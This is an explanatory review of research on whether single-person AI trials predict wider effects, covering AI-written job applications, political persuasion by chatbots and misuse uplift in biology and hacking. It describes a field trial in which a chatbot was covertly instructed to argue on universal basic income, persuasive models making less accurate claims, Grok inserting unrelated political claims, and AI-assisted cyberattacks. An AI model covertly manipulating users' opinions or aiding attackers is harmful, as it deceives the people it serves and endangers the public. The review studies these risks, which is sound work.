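Before ChatGPT's release, a letter that was one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as cutting her price by about $26. In the last months of the data, the same difference in quality was worth about $15. Before the release, better letters also took more time to write, and the workers who sent them were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Later, letter quality no longer predicted good work, and among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer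 scored lower.

Galdin and Silbert built a structural model to work out who would lose if letters became uninformative. It follows the same logic as the example of the ten applicants. Each worker knows her own ability and what doing the job would cost her. She chooses a price and how much effort to put into her letter, and effort comes more easily to abler workers. Employers see the price, the letter and characteristics such as reputation and country, then hire the worker who offers the best value or hire nobody.

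They estimated this model only on data from before ChatGPT, when letters still worked as signals. They first estimated how price and writing time affected a worker's chance of being hired, then inferred the ability and costs that would make sense of each worker's choices. For example, if a worker spent longer on a letter than the likely reward would justify for most people, they inferred that she found the effort easy and was therefore able. Employers valued an extra standard deviation of ability at 52 dollars, but workers' visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, though the correlation was weak (0.19).

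The remaining results come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert removed letters from the estimated model, kept workers' abilities and costs, and employers' preferences, the same, and calculated what prices workers would set and whom employers would hire.

| Outcome | Change without signals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
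| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total benefit | −4% |
| Employers' total benefit | Up by less than 1% |
| Combined benefit | −1% |

Without letters, employers rely more on price, and able workers with high costs cannot cut their prices enough to compete. Employers lose almost nothing overall, because the workers they hire are less able but accept lower wages. An evaluator who looked only at the share of jobs filled would miss most of these changes.

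Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that the direction of the change may have been predictable from their model, and they regard its size as the real finding. That size depends on a measure of ability inferred from how people wrote applications, not from tests of their work. They adjusted for differences in how efficiently people write, but a worker could still count as able because she had spare time or especially wanted the job.

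### How the simulation differs from the rollout

Letters lose all their value in the simulation, but in the real market they kept some of it, both in the months after the tool's launch and in 2024. Most applicants were not using the platform's tool, and employers could still learn something from a letter. Even among letters written with the tool, those that workers spent longer editing were more likely to win the job, although Cui and colleagues warn that the extra editing may not have caused this.

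The simulation also isolates one effect of AI, while the real market changed in many ways at once. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT's release to 63 after it. An application's chance of success fell to 45 percent of its earlier level, though employers filled jobs at 97 percent of the earlier rate. The average winning price fell from 113 to 108 dollars, close to the simulated drop in wages, but this is weak evidence for the model because so much else changed. Cui and colleagues saw no such fall in the first five months after the tool's launch.

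Employers in the model also have no way to replace the information they lose, whereas real employers can interview applicants. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest, and the article also mentions live tests. Such methods could prevent much of the simulated harm to able workers, but they take time that the simulation does not count. The loss could be worse than on Freelancer.com in markets for first jobs or college places, where applicants have no record of reviews.

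Neither study directly measured the ability of the people employers hired before and after the rollout, so the 19 and 14 percent figures are untested predictions for a market where letters are worthless.

### When AI makes signals more informative

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on whom it helps more. Suppose an expert's letter rates 6 and a novice's rates 4. If AI adds 1 to the expert's letter and 3 to the novice's, both rate 7 and an employer can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, they rate 9 and 5, and the difference is easier to see.

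They tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or start-ups. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Then 801 evaluators with experience of hiring or investing, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. On average, ChatGPT improved the pitches but increased evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 percent. The increase depends on how they measured error, and the average squared error hardly changed. Evaluators were also willing to pay 6 to 9 percent more for other evidence, such as a background check.

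For writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts knew the English terms of their field and could guide ChatGPT better. On one measure, evaluators' errors fell by about 16 percent for writers from these countries but rose by about 19 percent for writers from English-speaking countries. A second measure, based on evaluators' uncertainty, showed no improvement for either group. The experiment is therefore limited evidence that AI can make applications more informative. It does not show who would get hired, because evaluators judged pitches without filling any jobs.

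The kind of task may also matter. In a podcast episode named after the paper, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill told Benzell and Fradkin that many tests have a maximum score that too many people can nearly reach. AI raises weaker candidates' scores towards that maximum, while the best candidates have no room to improve. An employer who set a harder, more open-ended task might learn more about candidates by allowing AI than by banning it.

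AI may give applicants little advantage to lose. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026, accepted at the *Journal of Labor Economics*) reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not win applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by people.

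This result contradicts the idea that early users gain an edge, but not the idea that AI makes letters less informative. Even if the direct effect is zero, the global treatment effect can be negative, because it then consists entirely of spillovers. Abbas Nejad and colleagues used a calibrated structural model to estimate the possible losses from worse matching between workers and jobs. The recruiters' response also suggests that good letters might keep their value where employers can tell who wrote them, which employers on Freelancer.com could not do.

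Some of the disagreement may arise because the tools improve different things. If clear writing helps employers judge applicants, as van Inwegen and colleagues argued, wider use of their writing tool could improve hiring for everyone. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com valued applications tailored to the job but placed no detectable value on general qualities such as good English. A tool that corrects errors and one that imitates interest in a particular job could therefore have opposite effects if every applicant used them.

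### When employers use AI

A detailed job post can also be a signal, because an employer who takes the time to write one probably intends to hire. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports a large field experiment in which an online labour market offered AI-written first drafts to randomly chosen employers. These employers were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing, but the number of matches did not increase.

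The additional posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, and posts by employers with AI were more generic and less informative. If posts increase by 19 percent and matches stay the same, the share of posts that lead to a match falls by 16 percent. Jobseekers waste time on applications that are unlikely to succeed. A trial that measured only the number of posts and the time spent writing them would show a benefit and miss this wasted time. Even a comparison of matches could be too favourable to AI, because jobseekers who apply to the extra posts have less time to apply for jobs with employers in the control group.

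Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that platforms could charge employers a small fee, such as 10 cents or a dollar, to use AI for a job post. The fee could signal serious intent, as tailored letters once did for applicants, because an employer who expects to hire would hardly notice a dollar, while one with no real interest in hiring might not pay it.

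## Do persuasion experiments predict AI's effect on public opinion?

Most persuasion experiments measure how much one conversation with an AI changes a paid participant's opinion. The effect on public opinion also depends on how many people have such conversations, what they hear from the other side's AI, and how they react once they know that chatbots may be used to persuade them. A field experiment from November 2026 found that AI persuaded people much less in ordinary use than in a survey. No published experiment appears to have measured how political opinions change when rival campaigns use AI on the same people.

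### The standard survey experiment

Researchers ask participants how much they agree with a political statement, randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask everyone again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups afterwards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

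AI is also more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The advantage seems to come from how much the AI writes. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

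A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

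Effects also vary between elections. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, describes an experiment in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved people by about 10 points during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a platform similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

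- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The chatbot was to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

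The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. They also paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
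| Change in a hypothetical vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Median length of the passages naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the platform for all three groups, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Even with these additions, the chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

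### How much low exposure explains

Low exposure accounts for only part of the gap between 0.36 and 0.034. If the covert chatbot had been as persuasive as the overt conversation whenever it mentioned UBI, reaching 60 percent of people would have produced an average effect of about 0.22 (0.60 × 0.36). Conversely, if the whole measured effect fell on the people who encountered the argument, they moved by

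0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still less than a sixth of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues estimate a higher figure, 0.068 (confidence interval 0 to 0.136), because they count only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side, and the hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points.

A passing remark is a weaker treatment than a full conversation. Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last read about UBI days or weeks earlier. If the overt effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect did in the 2025 study, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, about twice the estimate of 0.068. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of encountering the argument was 0.14. Velez and colleagues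 warn against interpreting that figure as causal, because these people may differ from the rest.

More exposure of the same kind might not have increased the effect much. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. The same two models were persuasive in a separate survey experiment, where single conversations with them moved opinion on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

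This trial tested the effect of exposure to a covert chatbot but did not test interference. The chatbot's users were scattered among millions of voters who didn't have it, and no rival campaign responded with its own chatbot, so the result cannot be used to predict what would happen if many organizations tried covert persuasion at once.

### A two-sided model

Suppose campaigns A and B both use AI to persuade voters, in opposite directions. Reach is the share of voters who have a conversation with a campaign's AI, and effect is how far that conversation moves them. If the effects simply add up, then

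Net movement towards A = (A's reach × A's effect) − (B's reach × B's effect)

In these invented examples, effects are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Case | A's reach | A's effect | B's reach | B's effect | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A uses AI | 20% | 5 | 0% | – | +1.0 |
| Equal reach and effect | 20% | 5 | 20% | 5 | 0 |
| B reaches fewer people | 20% | 5 | 5% | 5 | +0.75 |
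| B's position is harder to argue | 20% | 5 | 20% | 3 | +0.4 |
| The same, with wider reach | 60% | 5 | 60% | 3 | +1.2 |

A survey experiment with A's chatbot would find an effect of 5 in every case. When both campaigns have AI, their effects cancel out only if reach multiplied by effect is the same for both. In the last row, both campaigns have the same technology and reach, but opinion moves further than when only A used AI, because wider reach increases the advantage of the position that is easier to argue. Even when the effects cancel out, as in the second row, a campaign that gave up AI would lose a point.

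The field experiment suggests that such asymmetries are real. Velez and colleagues wrote matching instructions for the two sides, but 65 percent of people assigned to the pro-UBI chatbot encountered the topic, compared with 56 percent of those assigned to the anti-UBI one. The covert chatbot moved opponents 0.057 standard deviations towards UBI and supporters 0.022 away from it. In the overt conversations, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22.

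The covert group began with 468 opponents and 855 supporters. For that mix, the covert effects imply a net shift of about 0.006 standard deviations in favour of UBI, and the overt effects imply about 0.19 against it, partly because supporters outnumbered opponents. The form of persuasion could therefore determine which side gains from equal access, though the exact figures are uncertain because the researchers compared opponents and supporters only after seeing the data.

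The result can also depend on what people would otherwise have used. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants talked aloud with an AI about whether something had gone "too far" or "not far enough". On a scale from −5 to 5, an AI arguing "not far enough" moved opinion by −0.96, while one arguing "too far" moved it by only 0.38. These effects would not cancel relative to no conversation. But an AI with no assigned side also moved opinion by −0.37, and relative to that AI the effects are −0.59 and 0.75, which are much closer in size. If voters already talk to ordinary chatbots about politics, the second comparison is more useful.

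Rival campaigns can have important effects even when average opinion doesn't change. Suppose A's supporters rate a policy at 70 and an equal number of B's supporters rate it at 30. If each campaign talks only to its own side and moves it by 5 points, the ratings become 75 and 25. The average is still 50, but the two groups are further apart. Also, if AI mainly persuades existing supporters to sign petitions, two rival petitions could both gain signatures.

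Access may also be less equal than it looks. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides use the best systems, the companies supplying those systems can influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Campaigns also choose how much persuasion to attempt, and that choice depends on their rivals. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. If the group has no rival and doesn't know which policy it will want next, it prefers an evenly divided public, because a small change in opinion then gives either policy a majority. If a rival may take over, an even split is risky because the rival could win the public back just as cheaply, so each group has a reason to build a larger majority. In this model, which has not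 been fitted to data, cheaper persuasion can therefore increase or reduce polarization.

### When people hear both sides

The two-sided model assumes that hearing both campaigns shifts a person's opinion by the sum of the campaigns' separate effects. But the person might ignore both, or find one argument much stronger after hearing the reply. The closest experiments concern questions of fact, and they suggest that the effects of two opposing AIs do more than cancel out.

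Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Some sessions had two AI advisers arguing opposite sides, and others had a single AI adviser that was right about half the time. Final accuracy was 70.1 percent with two advisers and 60.0 percent with one. When a single adviser contradicted a participant's correct answer, the participant abandoned it about half the time. People changed their answers less often with two advisers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

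*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate between two AIs raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a conversation with one AI did not raise it. An experiment with a single persuader may therefore exaggerate how easily AI could mislead people in a public argument where someone answers back. The results apply less clearly to policy views, which often depend on values as well as facts.

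Any such effect would grow quickly with reach. If two campaigns each independently reach 20 percent of voters, 4 percent hear both, but if each reaches 90 percent, 81 percent do. Evidence gathered while few people talk to political chatbots would therefore reveal little about what happens once most voters hear from several.

### Passing on what the AI said

People who change their minds may persuade others. Suppose each person whom AI moves by 5 points moves one friend by a fifth as much, and the friend does the same to someone else. The total movement per conversation is then

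5 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.2) = 6.25 points

A trial that measured only the first person would miss a fifth of the total effect. It would overestimate the effect if friends argued her out of her new opinion before she voted.

No published trial appears to have measured the opinions of untreated people whose friends or relatives talked to a persuasive AI. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, came closest. They had 83 people discuss economic growth and the environment with a chatbot and then with a person. Participants whose chatbot had always agreed with them expressed agreement in 49 percent of their exchanges with the person, against 31 percent for those whose chatbot had always disagreed. This shows that AI can change how people talk to each other, but the other person was a research assistant following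 a script, so the experiment could not show whether anyone else's opinion changed.

Simulations have examined longer chains of influence. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a persuader swayed some AI agents, which then spread its position through a network. When two persuaders competed, the outcome depended more on the topic and the models' existing leanings than on which persuader spoke first. The agents were language models, which may be easier or harder to persuade than people.

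An experiment with mixed groups of people and AI agents gives another reason not to extrapolate from low levels of use. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, paired participants at random for 40 rounds and had them describe the same abstract shape. When agents made up an eighth of the group, descriptions were 8 percent more alike than in a group of people only. At a third, they were 23 percent less alike. At three-quarters, agreement recovered, but the agents were then determining what the group agreed on. A forecast based on the first result would have wrongly predicted more similar descriptions in a group that was one-third AI. But the task was not political, and the group with the fewest agents had only three agents.

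### Warnings, distrust and responses by platforms

As persuasive AI becomes common, people may learn to resist it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. It reduced attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60 percent) and did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. Adding to the warning which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

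In the two-sided model, a warning that halves both campaigns' effects also halves the net movement. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, so a public campaign or a label that people see every day might have a smaller effect. The warning also did not teach people to tell good claims from bad ones, and that may be hard to do. In the study of expert persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

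Resistance to AI persuasion may also be uneven. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment on political misconceptions in which a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was biased against their party. The effect was clear on four of six topics. If voters come to distrust only the other side's AI, campaigns will find it harder to convert opponents but can still energize their own supporters. Political opponents could also accuse an accurate chatbot of bias to make it less persuasive.

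Distrust can also spread to campaigns. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain descriptions of campaign contacts, varying whether a human or an AI made contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. Respondents judged contact by AI less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form opinions. It also lowered their trust in the organization and made them more inclined to avoid campaign contact in future. If they also avoided human canvassers, one campaign's use of AI would harm campaigns that don't use it. However, respondents reacted only to descriptions, and AI contact did not consistently reduce their willingness to take part in the conversation.

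Users of the covert chatbot rated the platform as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as the control group during the experiment. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would face a trade-off, because more frequent or more forceful persuasion would be easier to detect. Outside auditors could repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and journalists soon reported it. Subtler persuasion might escape notice for longer. None of the experiments discussed here measures how much such reporting, or platforms blocking political chatbots, would reduce the effect on public opinion.

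### Whether trials overstate or understate the risk

Survey experiments probably overstate what a company could achieve by secretly changing the instructions of a general-purpose chatbot, because people seldom talk to it about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. The field experiment also used an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, and the researchers paid participants to keep talking. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on a familiar, divisive issue.

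Trials may understate the risk, mainly because most test a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. People may trust an assistant they have used for years, and repeated conversations could keep an effect from fading. The field experiment ran for only eight weeks, and its participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. A determined company could also train a model to persuade instead of relying on a restrained instruction.

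Trials can also miss a bias that popular chatbots share, which is another case of the missing intercept. If all of them leaned the same way on an issue, ordinary use of AI would shift both the treatment and control groups in that direction.

For campaigns that can get voters into long, open conversations, survey experiments are a better guide to the immediate effect of each conversation. Their main weakness is that they do not measure how many voters would agree to such a conversation, or what those voters would hear from the other side.

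Even a small effect could decide a close vote. Suppose a proposal has 49.8 percent support and a covert chatbot reaches half of its opponents. If one in a hundred of those it reaches changes sides, support rises by about 0.25 percentage points and the proposal passes. The field experiment's central estimate for the hypothetical vote is also one in a hundred, but its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, which includes zero.

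## What does misuse uplift for one person say about the risk to society?

In a misuse trial, researchers measure how much AI raises one person's chance of completing a task that an attacker would need to complete. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try and how many of them defenders stop, and wide access to AI can change both. A simple formula keeps these factors apart:

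Expected harmful successes = N × a × p × (1 − s)

N is the number of people who could attempt an attack, and a is the share who do. p is the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody stopped it, and s is the share of those would-be successes that defenders stop. An individual-level trial varies only p.

### How each term changes the total

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 potential attackers, 0.1 percent, or ten people, attempt an attack in a given year. Without AI, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success if nobody intervenes, and defenders stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

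| Case | Attempts | p | s | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 2% | 50% | 0.10 | 10% |
| AI raises p | 10 | 3% | 50% | 0.15 | 14% |
| Attempts also double | 20 | 3% | 50% | 0.30 | 26% |
| Defenders then stop more | 20 | 3% | 80% | 0.12 | 11% |

The last column assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently of each other. A trial would give the same result in all three cases with AI, a 50 percent increase in p. Yet the expected number of successes rises by 50 percent in the first case, triples in the second and rises by 20 percent in the third. To bring the number in the third case back to 0.10, defenders would have to stop 83 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

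Small changes in s matter most where defences are already good. If defenders stop 99 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, a fall to 98 percent doubles the number that get through, whereas a fall from 50 to 49 percent raises that number by only 2 percent.

### Laboratory trials in biology

In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Multiplying p in the illustration by these limits would give between 0.02 and 0.26 expected successes, so the uncertainty in p alone is as large as the effect of doubling attempts.

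The secondary results slightly favour AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI completed the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

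The trial was too small to be conclusive, because far fewer people finished than expected. Experts and forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Effects are larger when the work takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The need for practical skill in the laboratory probably explains much of the difference between this result and that of the laboratory trial. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model.

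A real attack would require stages that Hong and colleagues left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If an attack had four stages and AI multiplied the chance of passing each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of passing all four by about 4. The pooled model's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, which gives no sign of such compounding, but the interval is wide (0.69 to 2.35). If one stage remains impossible, p stays at zero despite progress on the others.

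*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience were asked to carry out a routine three-day procedure. Four of the five people with ChatGPT finished it within two attempts, as did three of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the ChatGPT group a lead at least this large half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

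The pilot is more useful for its remarks on design. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept participants apart because they had a lone attacker in mind, and noted that anyone worried about groups or institutions would also need to study uplift in a group setting. Hong and colleagues also had participants work alone, without messaging or email, and let them read online forums but not post on them.

### A hacking trial

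The effects were much larger in a recent cybersecurity trial. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a computer network with permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 people by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
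|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Share who reached the internal network | 65% | 15% |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Distinct findings by the whole group | 104 | 62 |

AI seems to have helped more people get far into the network, but not to have helped the best of them get further. The 13 people who reached the internal network with AI had findings on an average of 7.8 systems, compared with 8.0 for the three who reached it without AI.

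The last row of the table shows that a person with AI made 2.7 times as many findings as a person without it, but the group with AI made only 1.7 times as many distinct findings, because its members more often found the same things. Some of this overlap is inevitable in a network with a limited number of weaknesses. But Yu and colleagues observed that people using the same AI tended to follow similar attack paths. If most attackers relied on a few models, a defender who fixed the weaknesses those models usually find would block many attackers at once.

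The trial did not cover the other terms of the formula. All 40 people attacked the network because the researchers had recruited and paid them to, and none of the outcome measures recorded whether a defender would have noticed.

### More attacks on old weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published evidence that the number of attempts is changing. On 24 November 2026, it said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used AI agents running on software originally built for authorized testing. According to the NCSC, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents worked faster than people, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run. The increase affected several sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking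 rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

A trial that tested only whether AI lets people carry out new kinds of attack could have missed this change. Suppose a criminal can afford ten attacks, each with a 1 percent chance of success. If AI cuts the cost of an attack by nine-tenths, the criminal can afford 100 attacks, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 1, although p is the same. For this kind of crime, a must be the number of attempts per potential attacker, which can exceed 100 percent.

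The NCSC's statement is weaker evidence about harm. The agency mostly learns of attacks that somebody notices, and it described the AI agents as noisy and easy to detect, so their attacks may be over-represented among those it knows about. It also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The situation also changed quickly. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

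### New attackers, groups and paid services

AI may also draw in people who would not otherwise have attempted misuse. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed novices in hacking competitions and found that AI agents made it easier for them to get started. The novices were learning a legal skill, but criminals can get the same help. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that AI can make rare expertise widely available, which would especially benefit average criminals.

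How much a rises should depend on motive. People who steal for money have a reason to try more often when their odds improve or their costs fall. Few people want to cause a deadly epidemic, and easier laboratory work does not make anyone want to, though it might encourage someone who already does. Criminals also compete for victims, so the number of attacks can grow faster than the number of victims, as when ten criminals break into the same badly protected company.

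Groups can make uplift larger or smaller than it is for individuals, depending on how their members work together:

- If one success is enough, five people who each have a 10 percent chance succeed 41 percent of the time. Doubling each person's chance raises this to 67 percent, only 1.6 times as high.
- If three specialists must all succeed at their own part, raising each one's chance from 50 to 60 percent raises the group's chance from 12.5 to 21.6 percent. Each person's chance is 1.2 times as high, and the group's is 1.7 times as high.

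AI could also replace the group. Someone who once had to find an accomplice with the right skills, and risk that the accomplice would go to the police, might ask a model instead. This would increase N, because N would then include people who could never have assembled a team.

Attackers can also sell their skills. If an expert uses AI to build an attack tool and sells it cheaply, the buyers benefit from AI even if they never use a model themselves. Once such tools are common, people with and without their own AI access might do equally well in a trial, even though AI has made both groups more dangerous. This shared increase is another missing intercept. There are signs of such a market. The NCSC attributed attackers' low costs largely to widely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

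### How defenders respond

Defenders use AI too. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how AI could help them harden systems and detect threats. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, without a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC's chief executive said that a single update from a major company now fixed hundreds of weaknesses, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

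A security fix protects nobody until an organisation installs it. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) quotes security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. A hospital, for instance, has to decide who may shut down a ward's computers for an urgent repair, while an attacker needs nobody's agreement. The NCSC therefore expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

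Defenders can also run out of capacity. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms cannot keep up with the rise in attacks, though others disagree. Suppose a team can investigate 100 attempted intrusions a week and stops every one it investigates. If the number of attempts that would otherwise succeed rises from 100 to 150 a week, the number that get through rises from 0 to 50, even though no attacker has become more skilful.

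The balance may shift back over time. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, recalls that automated hacking tools caused similar alarm in the 2000s. Attackers adopted them, but defenders also used them to test their own systems. The commentary argues that such tools often do the most damage before defenders have adapted.

Cybersecurity defenders can adapt quickly because they face frequent attacks, learn from each one they detect, and can send one software fix to millions of machines. In biology, defenders see very few attempts and may learn little before the first successful attack. Testing and manufacturing vaccines and treatments usually takes months or years. Governments also have less control over biological materials than over nuclear ones. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that states can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, whereas biological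 threats start from substances abundant in nature.

If s hardly changes for several years, an increase in p produces an almost proportional increase in the number of successes. A trial's estimate of the proportional increase in risk is therefore likely to stay relevant for longer in biology than in cybersecurity, where changes by defenders or attackers can make it outdated within weeks. The formula also leaves out the damage per success, which differs between the two fields. A typical computer intrusion harms one organisation, whereas a successful biological attack could harm a very large number of people.

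### Safeguards and the next-best model

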